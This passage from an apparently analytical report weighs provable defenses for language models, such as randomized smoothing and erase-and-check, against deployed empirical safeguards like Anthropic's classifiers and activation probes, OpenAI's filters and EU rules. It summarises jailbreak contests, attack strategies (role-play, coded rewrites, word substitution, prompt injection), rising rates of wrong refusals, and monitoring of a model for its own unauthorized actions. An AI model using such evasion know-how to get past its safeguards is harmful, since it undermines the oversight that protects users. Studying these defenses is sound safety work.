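| Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 8) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

The relative loss falls with size in Gemma and OLMo but not in Qwen. The largest Gemma and OLMo models lose about as many points as the smallest, but their relative loss is lower because they score far higher to begin with. The relative loss is still the better measure, because it approximates the chance that damage to the text spoils an otherwise good answer.

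A purer test of reading ability leaves every letter in place and changes only how the text reaches the model. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school mathematics problems as single characters instead of the usual longer tokens. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 59% of its score, the 1.7-billion model 31%, the 4-billion model 5% and the 32-billion model 3%. Most of the improvement had occurred by 4 billion parameters.

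Llama 3.1 also improved with size, from a 16% loss at 8 billion parameters to 6% at 70 billion. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost slightly more than a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that no single design feature easily explains such differences between model families.

Deleted words are a harder case, because the information is no longer in the text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts in four ways and tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including the recent Gemma 4. Deleting or replacing words did the most harm, shuffling letters inside words did less, and adding irrelevant sentences did the least. Performance fell most on questions about facts in a passage. They never damaged the answer choices or the words in the passage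 that contained the answer. Smoothing does not spare those words, so its losses would be larger.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on model size. The researchers deleted up to half the words from 1,000 sentences and measured how far this shifted the next-token predictions of 18 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. All the models followed nearly the same curve, with a typical spread of 2% around the average. Differences between models accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the results.

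This measure has weaknesses. The agreement score starts at 1 and cannot fall below about 0.31, which makes the models look more alike than they are. A model can also change its next-token predictions and still reach the right answer. Certifying five replaced words requires a deletion rate above 87%, well beyond the range tested. Even so, the results do not suggest that a model with 72 billion parameters handles missing words much better than one with 1.5 billion.

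### Why four models do not make a scaling law

The scores that Lin and colleagues report for the DR-Smoothing experiments imply that SmoothLLM lowered Vicuna's instruction-following score by 48%, Llama 2's by 54% and Qwen2.5's by 49%, but GPT-3.5's by only 30%. This seems at first to show an advantage for a larger model.

A scaling law describes how a result changes with size among models that differ in little else. Three of the four models here have 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not published the size of the fourth, GPT-3.5. The models also differ in their training data, their tokens and the year they came out. General ability doesn't explain the gap either, since Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5 scored almost the same without a defense.

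The choice of defense mattered far more than the choice of model. With DR-Smoothing and trained repairs, the same four models lost between 3% and 8%.

Training on damaged text may also help more reliably than making the model larger. Garg and Beck trained a small model to continue number sequences, then trained it further on sequences in which half the numbers were damaged. Before this extra training, the model's accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were damaged. Afterwards, it fell that far only when 90% were damaged. Accuracy on undamaged sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. When the extra training used sequences with 90% of the numbers damaged, accuracy on undamaged ones dropped to 60%. Number sequences tolerate damage unusually well, because a few surviving numbers can reveal the rule. With Llama 3, the gains from such training depended on the task and were largest for questions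 about a passage.

Instructions can help too. Zhuo and colleagues inserted a meaningless character after every character of the mathematics problems, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 43% of them. It solved 66% when they told it to remove the noise first, and 79% when they also gave it one worked example. This works for inserted noise because all the original text is still there.

### Larger models under attack

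If larger models resisted attacks on their own, a provider would have less need for a provable defense. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, both from families that predate 2025. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as recognizing spam or judging film reviews. Three automated attacks each added 10 or 25 tokens to the end of the text, and the researchers counted only the examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack.

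Making a model larger did not by itself reliably make it harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference in a task that compared the lengths of two words. Among Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on two of the four classification tasks.

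Larger chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests more reliably under attack than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, because larger models learn robustness from fewer examples.

They reached that view through experiments with adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks a model, adds the attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data, and repeats. After five rounds, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing in total, because each round used more.

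Larger models trained against text added at the end of the prompt also resisted a slightly different attack, text inserted 90% of the way through, better than small models did. No model of any size reliably resisted text added at the beginning. Erase-and-check, by contrast, can protect against a block of text added anywhere in the prompt.

At each model size, when the defender doubled the computing spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually pass to defenders. They are extrapolating from three attacks and one kind of training, and their results concern an empirical defense rather than a provable one.

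### The defense's share of the computing

When a provider smooths the main model itself, the defense's relative cost does not fall as the model grows, because ten full answers cost ten times as much as one at any model size. Cheaper processors don't change this ratio, since they reduce the cost with and without the defense by the same proportion.

The ratio of defended to undefended cost can fall if the main model produces only a short verdict on each altered copy and then answers once. In the earlier example, with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, ten verdicts raised the bill to 3.9 times the undefended price. If a newer model produces 5,000 tokens for the same prompt, including its reasoning, reading the prompt accounts for only about 4% of the undefended bill. Ten verdicts then raise the bill to about 1.4 times the undefended price, provided the model produces them without long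 reasoning.

Using a separate filter saves the most computing. Suppose the main model grows until each answer takes ten times as much computing, while the filter stays the same. A filter that used 1% of the main model's computing now uses 0.1%, so 100 copies add 10% to the computing per answer instead of doubling it.

Whether the filter can stay small depends on its task. Howe and colleagues found that, before any attack, the smallest Pythia model identified spam with 98% accuracy and the largest with 99%. On the harder task of identifying harmless replies, they scored 59% and 69%, where guessing scores about 50%. A filter much weaker than the main model may also fail to interpret a disguised request that the main model can still answer. When Zhuo and colleagues split problems into single characters, the smallest Qwen3 model solved 24% of them and the largest 93%. A provider that upgrades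 its main model may therefore have to upgrade the filter too, and lose part of the saving.

A more accurate filter would need fewer copies for each certificate. In the earlier example of five replaced words at 10% retention, a filter that was right on every copy would need 73 copies, while one that was right on 95% of them would need about 440.

### The radius a larger model can reach

With deletion, the retention rate limits the radius even for a perfect model. If a filter is right on 95% of the copies at 10% retention, its radius is five words, and a larger model could raise that to six at most.

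A larger model could help more by classifying texts from fewer words. If it still classified 95% of the copies correctly when each kept only 5% of the words, or about ten words of a 200-word text, the radius would rise from five words to 11. Tao and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this from size alone, though training for the purpose might achieve it. Size also doesn't help with a typical short harmful request, which has too few words that indicate harm for a majority vote to certify.

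Images smoothed with random noise have no such ceiling, so a better model can improve results more. The table tracks results on ImageNet, where a classifier must choose among 1,000 categories. The radius is 1 on a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, that covers a change to every value of about two-thirds of one of the usual 255 brightness steps, which nobody would notice, or a much larger change to a few pixels.

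| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 2019 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with diffusion denoising | 2022 | 77% | 54% |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | 2026 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 2026 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Best undefended classifiers | | about 91% | none |

The 2019 figures are from Cohen and colleagues, who trained a classifier of about 25 million parameters on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) first cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, then passed it to a strong ordinary classifier. The two models had roughly 860 million parameters together, and neither needed retraining for the defense. Clean accuracy rose by 20 points and certified accuracy by 17. These results are dated,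 but they are the clearest case in which better and larger models reduced the accuracy lost to a provable defense. Since the method and the models changed together, size may account for only part of the gain.

LipNeXt scores lower at this radius, but it needs only one run per picture. It is a large improvement on an older single-run model with 51 million parameters, which reached 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy. Its design also reduces the time needed to train larger models. On the same hardware, the version with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for each pass through the training data, while an earlier competing model with 86 million took 10.5.

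Larger models show steady but modest gains. In a test on 400 ImageNet categories, a sixteenfold increase in parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At both sizes, a little under 60% of the correct answers were certified at that radius.

On smaller datasets, making a model larger can reduce its certified accuracy. The table shows *LipNeXt*'s results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images on which the best undefended classifiers exceed 99% accuracy.

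| Parameters | Added synthetic pictures | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, the larger model had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. The paper attributes this to overfitting, in which a model fits a small training set too closely. Adding synthetic pictures from a diffusion model solved the problem. On this dataset, the lack of data limited certified accuracy more than the number of parameters did. At radius 0.42, the extra pictures raised the 256-million-parameter model's certified accuracy by 11.6 points, and then doubling the model's size added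 only 0.9.

Designers of single-run classifiers still have to choose between accuracy and radius. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model had a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 0.14 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the point on this trade-off where the classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This method makes the choice easier but does not remove the trade-off, and the paper tests it only on small images.

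None of this transfers directly to language models. They relate words to one another through a mechanism called attention, and the LipNeXt paper notes that the limit it uses on how fast the output can change is hard to impose on attention.

### Lost details, longer inputs and more steps

Some losses will remain however good models become. A model can guess a missing "Christmas" after "Merry", but not the digits of a deleted invoice number. Answering the original prompt after the vote keeps this loss out of the answers, but the vote may still depend on the missing details.

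Newer models also accept much longer inputs, which can lower accuracy and increase the computation a defense needs. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background text in front of the mathematics problems. Without noise, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still solved about 96% of them with the longest addition. When a meaningless character followed every character, the same addition cut its accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%. Longer text can help a deletion certificate when it repeats the same evidence, but it greatly increases the computation for erase-and-check, which needs about two million checks to defend a 100,000-token document against one added block of up to 20 tokens.

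The losses compound when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps. If the defense spoils a share of the steps, each independently of the others, and one spoiled step ruins the task, the share of tasks that survive is

(1 − loss per step)^(number of steps).

| Loss per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 67% |

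A 2% loss would be hard to detect on most of the tests of answer quality described earlier, but if it occurs at each step, only 36% of 50-step tasks succeed. Better models may not help if people also give them longer tasks. If the loss halves to 1% but the task doubles to 100 steps, the success rate is still about 37%.

The calculation overstates the loss for agents that can recover. If an agent notices and corrects nine out of ten spoiled steps, a 2% loss becomes 0.2%, and 90% of 50-step tasks survive. Wrong refusals are probably easier to recover from than subtly wrong answers, because the agent can tell that it got no answer and try another way. This favors defenses that vote only on whether to proceed.

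The small chance of a false certificate adds up in the same way. With a 0.1% chance at each step, the chance of at least one false certificate in 50 steps can approach 5%. Bringing the total back to 0.1% takes only about 57% more copies per step when all the copies agree, so this problem takes much less computation to fix than the loss of quality.

It is unclear how these effects balance out on the strongest current models. None of the certificates cited here comes from a 2026 frontier model. Chen and colleagues came closest to the frontier of their time, with a filter built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. Providers may have run such tests without publishing them. Outsiders could run them too, because smoothing only requires running the model many times. At the prices assumed earlier, it would cost about $50 to certify the verdicts on 500 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, with 1,000 copies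 per prompt and 10% retention.

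## What providers deploy today and why

AI providers already use safeguards that require extra computing and turn away some harmless requests. How much of each they have accepted gives a rough idea of what they would accept from a provable defense. The best-documented examples are two empirical defenses from Anthropic, whose researchers found that a filter adding about 24% to computing was hard to deploy, and then built one that adds about 1%.

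### Anthropic's first filters

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one that checks requests and one that checks answers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on permitted and forbidden content, and had its model Claude generate many example prompts and answers from it. Anthropic then trained the filters on these examples. In the tests, the filters covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

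In a two-month contest, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing an early prototype of Anthropic's jailbreak defense. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none of them found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing, and Anthropic conceded that it might not be practical to deploy.

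A revised version of the filters required less computing. Anthropic tested it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant.

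Anthropic then let the public attack the system for a week in February 2025. Four people got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid $55,000 in prizes. The cheaper version had not matched the prototype's clean record, although the demo's automatic grading gave attackers faster feedback than they would get in real life.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the computing and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of this system. If Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in six months on answering customers, as assumed earlier, and the filters guarded every request, the 23.7% of extra computing would cost about $1.1 billion. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, refusing an extra 0.38% would mean 380,000 more refusals a day. Anthropic might accept higher figures than these,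 since "limited" does not mean "prevented", but these were high enough for it to look for a system that needed less computing and made fewer refusals.

### A cheap check before the expensive one

The old filters checked requests and answers separately, so an attacker could get an answer past them if it looked harmful only alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a single filter that checks the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. It was harder to evade but used 50% more computing than the old pair.

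To reduce the cost, they added a cheaper check that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the expensive filter. An alarm from this check leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, so it can raise many false alarms without bothering users.

In the final system, the lightweight check is a linear probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. It averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already produced the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion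 parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a filter built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system acts on a weighted average of the two scores. In December 2025, the researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its results, which is called a shadow deployment. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the filter, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

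The table compares the four designs tested. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Computing, relative to the old pair | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
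| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which is about a 29-fold reduction relative to the old pair of classifiers. Dividing the original 23.7% overhead by 29 gives 0.8%, which fits the estimate of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

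The new design explains less of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% than it appears to. The researchers' own version of the old pair, with its threshold set for this comparison, refused only 0.073% of traffic. The design with two filters and no probe refused even less than the final system.

The attack tests are encouraging, but the numbers are small. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. If it had been as easy to break as the old pair, they would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the design with two filters, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

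### What the same money would buy from smoothing

Smoothing can't save compute the way a probe does, because each altered copy is a new text that the main model would have to process before a probe could score it. Escalating only flagged inputs to a smoothed classifier doesn't work either, because the guarantee wouldn't cover attacks that an uncertified first check missed.

A vote among a small number of copies could still be affordable. With the 1% filter and 10% retention rate assumed earlier, ten copies add about as much to the bill as Anthropic's final system does, but they reliably withstand one replaced word at best. A hundred copies add about 10% and withstand four replaced words.

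A filter that uses so little compute may be too weak for the job. Anthropic's 2025 filters read each exchange once and added 23.7% to inference compute. If a smoothed filter used as much compute per word, reading ten copies, each with a tenth of the words, would add about 24%, and reading a hundred would add about 237%. The smoothed filter would protect against one to four replaced words, and only in texts that a filter can judge from a tenth of their words.

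Wrong refusals are a bigger obstacle. Erase-and-check refused 2% to 3% of easy harmless prompts when it defended against 20 added tokens, at least 40 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flags. Most tests of provable defenses are also too small to detect a rate as low as Anthropic's. A researcher needs about 6,000 harmless requests without a single refusal to show with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly refuses fewer than one in 2,000. Kumar and colleagues used 120 harmless requests for their result on six scattered tokens.

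### Safeguards at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similarly structured defenses. The company trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests in biology, chemistry and computer security, and adds filters. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects and, if so, passes it to a slower model that reasons about whether the answer breaks the rules. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers read Astra's activations as it writes. If they raise an alarm, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it.

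OpenAI has accepted a noticeable rise in wrong refusals in biology. SecureBio, an outside group that tests biological safeguards, found that the guarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model from July 2026. Wrong refusals rose from 1% to 4.7% of harmless requests. Anthropic's 0.05% is not comparable because it covers all traffic, not just questions about biology.

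OpenAI also checks who its users are, to avoid wrongly refusing legitimate ones. With standard limits, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks in which a security researcher needs working proof that a flaw is exploitable. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted defenders. A provider can therefore reduce wrong refusals by vetting users, without improving the filter.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company also delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened protections, and warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorized actions whenever customers have the model use tools, at what the system card calls "significant compute cost". This monitoring guards more against the model's own misbehavior than against jailbreaks, but it shows that a provider will spend heavily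 on safeguards for its riskiest model.

Some of the spending is a one-time cost per model that does not grow with the number of requests. One part of OpenAI's automated attack testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 processor. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, that comes to about $600,000, which is little for a large provider.

In September 2026, Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public as a safeguard, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the company's other mitigations as model training, safeguards that act while the model runs, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, controls on the model's own behavior, and trusted access for selected users.

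### Evidence on production use

None of these sources describes a provider or industry running smoothing, or any other provable defense, in production. Anthropic and OpenAI describe only empirical defenses, and none of Google's headings for its mitigations names a provable one. This is weak evidence that no one has deployed one. OpenAI's public summary omits details that could help attackers, and a heading such as "Inference-time Safeguards" could cover many things. Microsoft, Meta or a bank could also be using a provable defense without disclosing it.

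Researchers who work on certificates would have good reason to mention a real customer, but they report little adoption. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the research in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* but concede that certified defenses "are not widely adopted". Two years later, Cullen and colleagues wrote that certification projects had remained at low levels of technology readiness. They called for openly checked, production-ready code like that of OpenDP, which turned research on data privacy into usable software.

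The 2026 papers still describe cost as a barrier. *LipNeXt* calls the computing for smoothing prohibitive, and in November Zargarbashi and colleagues wrote that strong certificates of this kind are often too expensive to deploy. Both papers propose cheaper alternatives, which gives the researchers a reason to stress the expense. Neither paper names a company that pays it.

Li's work on network intrusion comes closest to an industrial use, though it is a research test and not a running product. In every case, the smoothed classifier withstood simulated attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because the attack tests counted only connections that the classifier had already labeled correctly. Still, it illustrates why a buyer who compares one product's certified accuracy with another's record against known attacks will tend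 to prefer the product without a certificate, even if the two are equally strong.

### What a certificate is worth

Cost is only part of the explanation, because researchers also disagree about how useful a certificate is. Cullen and colleagues object that a doctored input can have a certificate too, and Mangal and colleagues reply to this objection in their paper. Suppose a filter flags a text it receives, with a certificate that replacing up to three words would not change the result. If an attacker replaced at most three words, the filter would have flagged the original text as well. The company doesn't need to know whether anyone tampered with the text. If the attacker may add words instead, the certificate on the received text has to cover removing words, because removing the additions restores the original. Zargarbashi and colleagues build this reversal into their method.

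Cullen and colleagues accept that the decision is safe if the attacker stays within the radius, but they question whether attackers do. They point out that a radius in one measure of distance may give little protection in another, and that the usual image certificates are unlikely to cover a rotated picture. They also warn that an attacker who sees a certificate can skip searching within the radius, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access.

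Mangal and colleagues argue that models in security-critical uses should at least resist small changes to their inputs. They reason that a model must be relying on something irrelevant if a difference no human would notice changes its decision, like an image classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. They add that training for this robustness can help a model handle unfamiliar data and make its decisions easier to interpret. They acknowledge that real attackers can make larger changes, but argue that nobody can define "means the same" precisely enough for a proof. If a second model judges whether two inputs mean the same, an attacker can try to fool both models at once.

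This limit is serious for chatbots because people can rephrase their requests. "How do I close a program that has frozen?" and "What stops an app when it no longer responds?" ask nearly the same thing but have no words in common, so turning one into the other means replacing all nine words. A certificate with a radius of nine would cover that change, but it would also cover every other nine-word text, and the filter would have to give them all the same verdict. More computing or a better model cannot solve this, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

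Changing one word can also make a harmless request harmful, as in "How do I kill this process?" and "How do I kill this person?" A filter that correctly passes the first question and flags the second cannot be certified against even a one-word replacement in either. Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy and certified robustness need not conflict in theory, but they assume that inputs with different correct labels are at least twice the radius apart, which is often untrue of short requests.

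Anthropic's public demo suggests that real attackers seldom limit themselves to small edits. Most of the successful strategies rewrote the whole request, for example as role-play or in coded form. Only one, replacing telltale words, resembles the edits that a certificate for a limited number of word changes could cover.

In its threat planning, OpenAI assumes that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so it worries more about persistent probing than about a single answer that slips through. In computer security, it also looks for harmful projects that a user has split into permissible steps across sessions or accounts. A certificate is a real advantage against persistent attackers because, apart from a small chance of sampling error, it holds within its radius however many times they try. But it cannot link the separate steps of a plan when each step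 is allowed.

For jailbreaks, Cullen and colleagues have the stronger case. Mangal and colleagues' argument works better when attackers can change only a small part of the input, such as one of ten retrieved documents or some fields of network traffic. The wider benefits are a weaker reason to adopt smoothing because they come largely from robust training, which a provider can use without certifying anything after deployment. Mangal and colleagues consider certification useful mainly as part of training, whereas a provider would normally add smoothing to a finished chat model.

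### Reasons to adopt one by choice

Published safety policies are the best-documented motive for spending on safeguards. Anthropic hoped its first classifiers would let it release more capable models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which permits release if safeguards reduce the risks to acceptable levels. OpenAI held Astra back under its Preparedness Framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further mitigations, and commits the company to protocols for detecting when a model reaches them.

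The companies have spent money and time on these policies, but the policies give them no particular reason to adopt certificates. Anthropic requires an acceptable level of risk, and OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. Each company decides for itself whether it has met its standard, and both have relied on empirical defenses. OpenAI states that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and costly to find.

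A provable defense would cost less if it covered only a few dangerous subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) already describes safeguards adapted to what each model can do. If 1% of requests concern biology, a defense that doubles the computing for those requests adds only about 1% to the total bill, and it wrongly refuses far fewer people. But the check that sorts requests by subject would need a provable defense too, or an attacker could disguise a biology question as something else.

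Business customers may have more use for a guarantee, especially if their chatbots read documents from strangers. A deployer can set up a system such as RobustRAG, which reduced accuracy only slightly on multiple-choice questions, without waiting for the provider.

A provable defense would compete with defenses built into the model. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of the company's automated attacks hidden in outside content, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attack in 480 still gets through, and an attacker can keep trying, so a provable defense would add some protection. It is unclear how much business customers would pay for it.

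A guarantee might also improve a provider's reputation, but it could damage that reputation if someone broke the system with a change outside the threat model. The proof would still be correct, but most customers would think the provider had broken its promise. Cullen and colleagues compare such guarantees to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data, which companies can be tempted to advertise while giving few details. Providers can already improve their reputations with less risk by inviting attacks, paying prizes and publishing the results, as Anthropic did.

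User complaints discourage providers from adopting defenses that refuse more requests. Anthropic lists user frustration among the drawbacks of its first filters. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and plans to reduce that friction. Competition adds to the pressure. If only one provider adopts a slower and stricter defense, it alone bears the drawbacks, and its users can switch to a rival.

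The strongest reason for providers not to adopt provable defenses voluntarily is that empirical defenses have improved so quickly. Anthropic cut the extra computing its defenses need from about 24% to about 1% in less than a year. OpenAI tested its models, without their outside filters, on attack prompts about high-risk biology. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of them, and Astra, released two months later, refused 97.3%. This difference exaggerates the progress because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Sol's low score also shows how badly a recent flagship model can do against new attacks. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so the improvement was not just memorization. As long as retraining can fix known weaknesses this quickly, a provider has little commercial reason to pay for a proof that covers only a few replaced words.

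## Whether regulation requires a provable defense

None of the AI laws described below requires a provable defense. The laws in the European Union, two American states and China require tests, documented processes and some disclosure, and they mostly leave the choice of defense to the provider. A certificate could count as evidence under several of them. Legislators could write a stricter rule, but if they wrote it carelessly, a provider could satisfy it with a worthless certificate.

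### The EU's rule on manipulated inputs

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or works as a safety component in a product. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Under paragraph 5, they must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their outputs, and their defenses must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks through manipulated inputs.

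An empirical defense can meet that description. A filter that catches most known attacks, combined with monitoring and a plan for fixing new weaknesses, covers all five verbs without a proof. Paragraph 4 has stronger wording, "as resilient as possible", but that wording applies to errors and faults, not attacks.

An authority could in principle decide that only a certificate is appropriate for some very risky use, but this would be hard to justify while no provider is known to run one in production. It would be easier to justify for a system such as the network intrusion detector, where an attacker controls only certain fields, than for a chatbot.

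The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may also limit the rule. It clearly fits a stranger who plants text in a document the system will read, but it fits a paying customer who attempts a jailbreak less well. Courts will have to decide whether the phrase covers such a customer.

Article 15 also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested it. A provider could report certified accuracy at a stated radius if it has a provable defense, or an attack success rate if it doesn't. The instructions go to the deployer and not necessarily to the public.

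In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in both Article 15 and the Act's rule for the most capable models. Their analysis is intended for the people writing standards and benchmarks. Those standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

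Late standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a status page last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

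For manipulated inputs, the key document is CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft cybersecurity standard from May 2026, planned for publication in January 2027. It has sections on adversarial testing, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. Its introduction states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". This does not rule out certificates, which don't cover all possible attacks either. But another principle in the draft lets a provider replace any technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. A provider could easily use that principle to avoid smoothing, by citing the computing it requires and the wrong refusals it causes.

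The draft also describes an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which is the kind of change a radius measures. Its definition of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the system instructions directly or hides them in a document, sets no size limit. A certificate for three replaced words would therefore be relevant evidence about adversarial examples but provide little evidence about prompt injection.

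Technical objections may not change the first version of the standard. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that they could skip the final vote on a draft that had received a positive response from their members, and address the comments in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

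A separate standard on robustness is further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists August 4, 2026 as the start of the German project for that standard, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply.

### The most capable models

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 55 applies to the most capable of them, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". It requires their providers to evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). This duty to test and keep records has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

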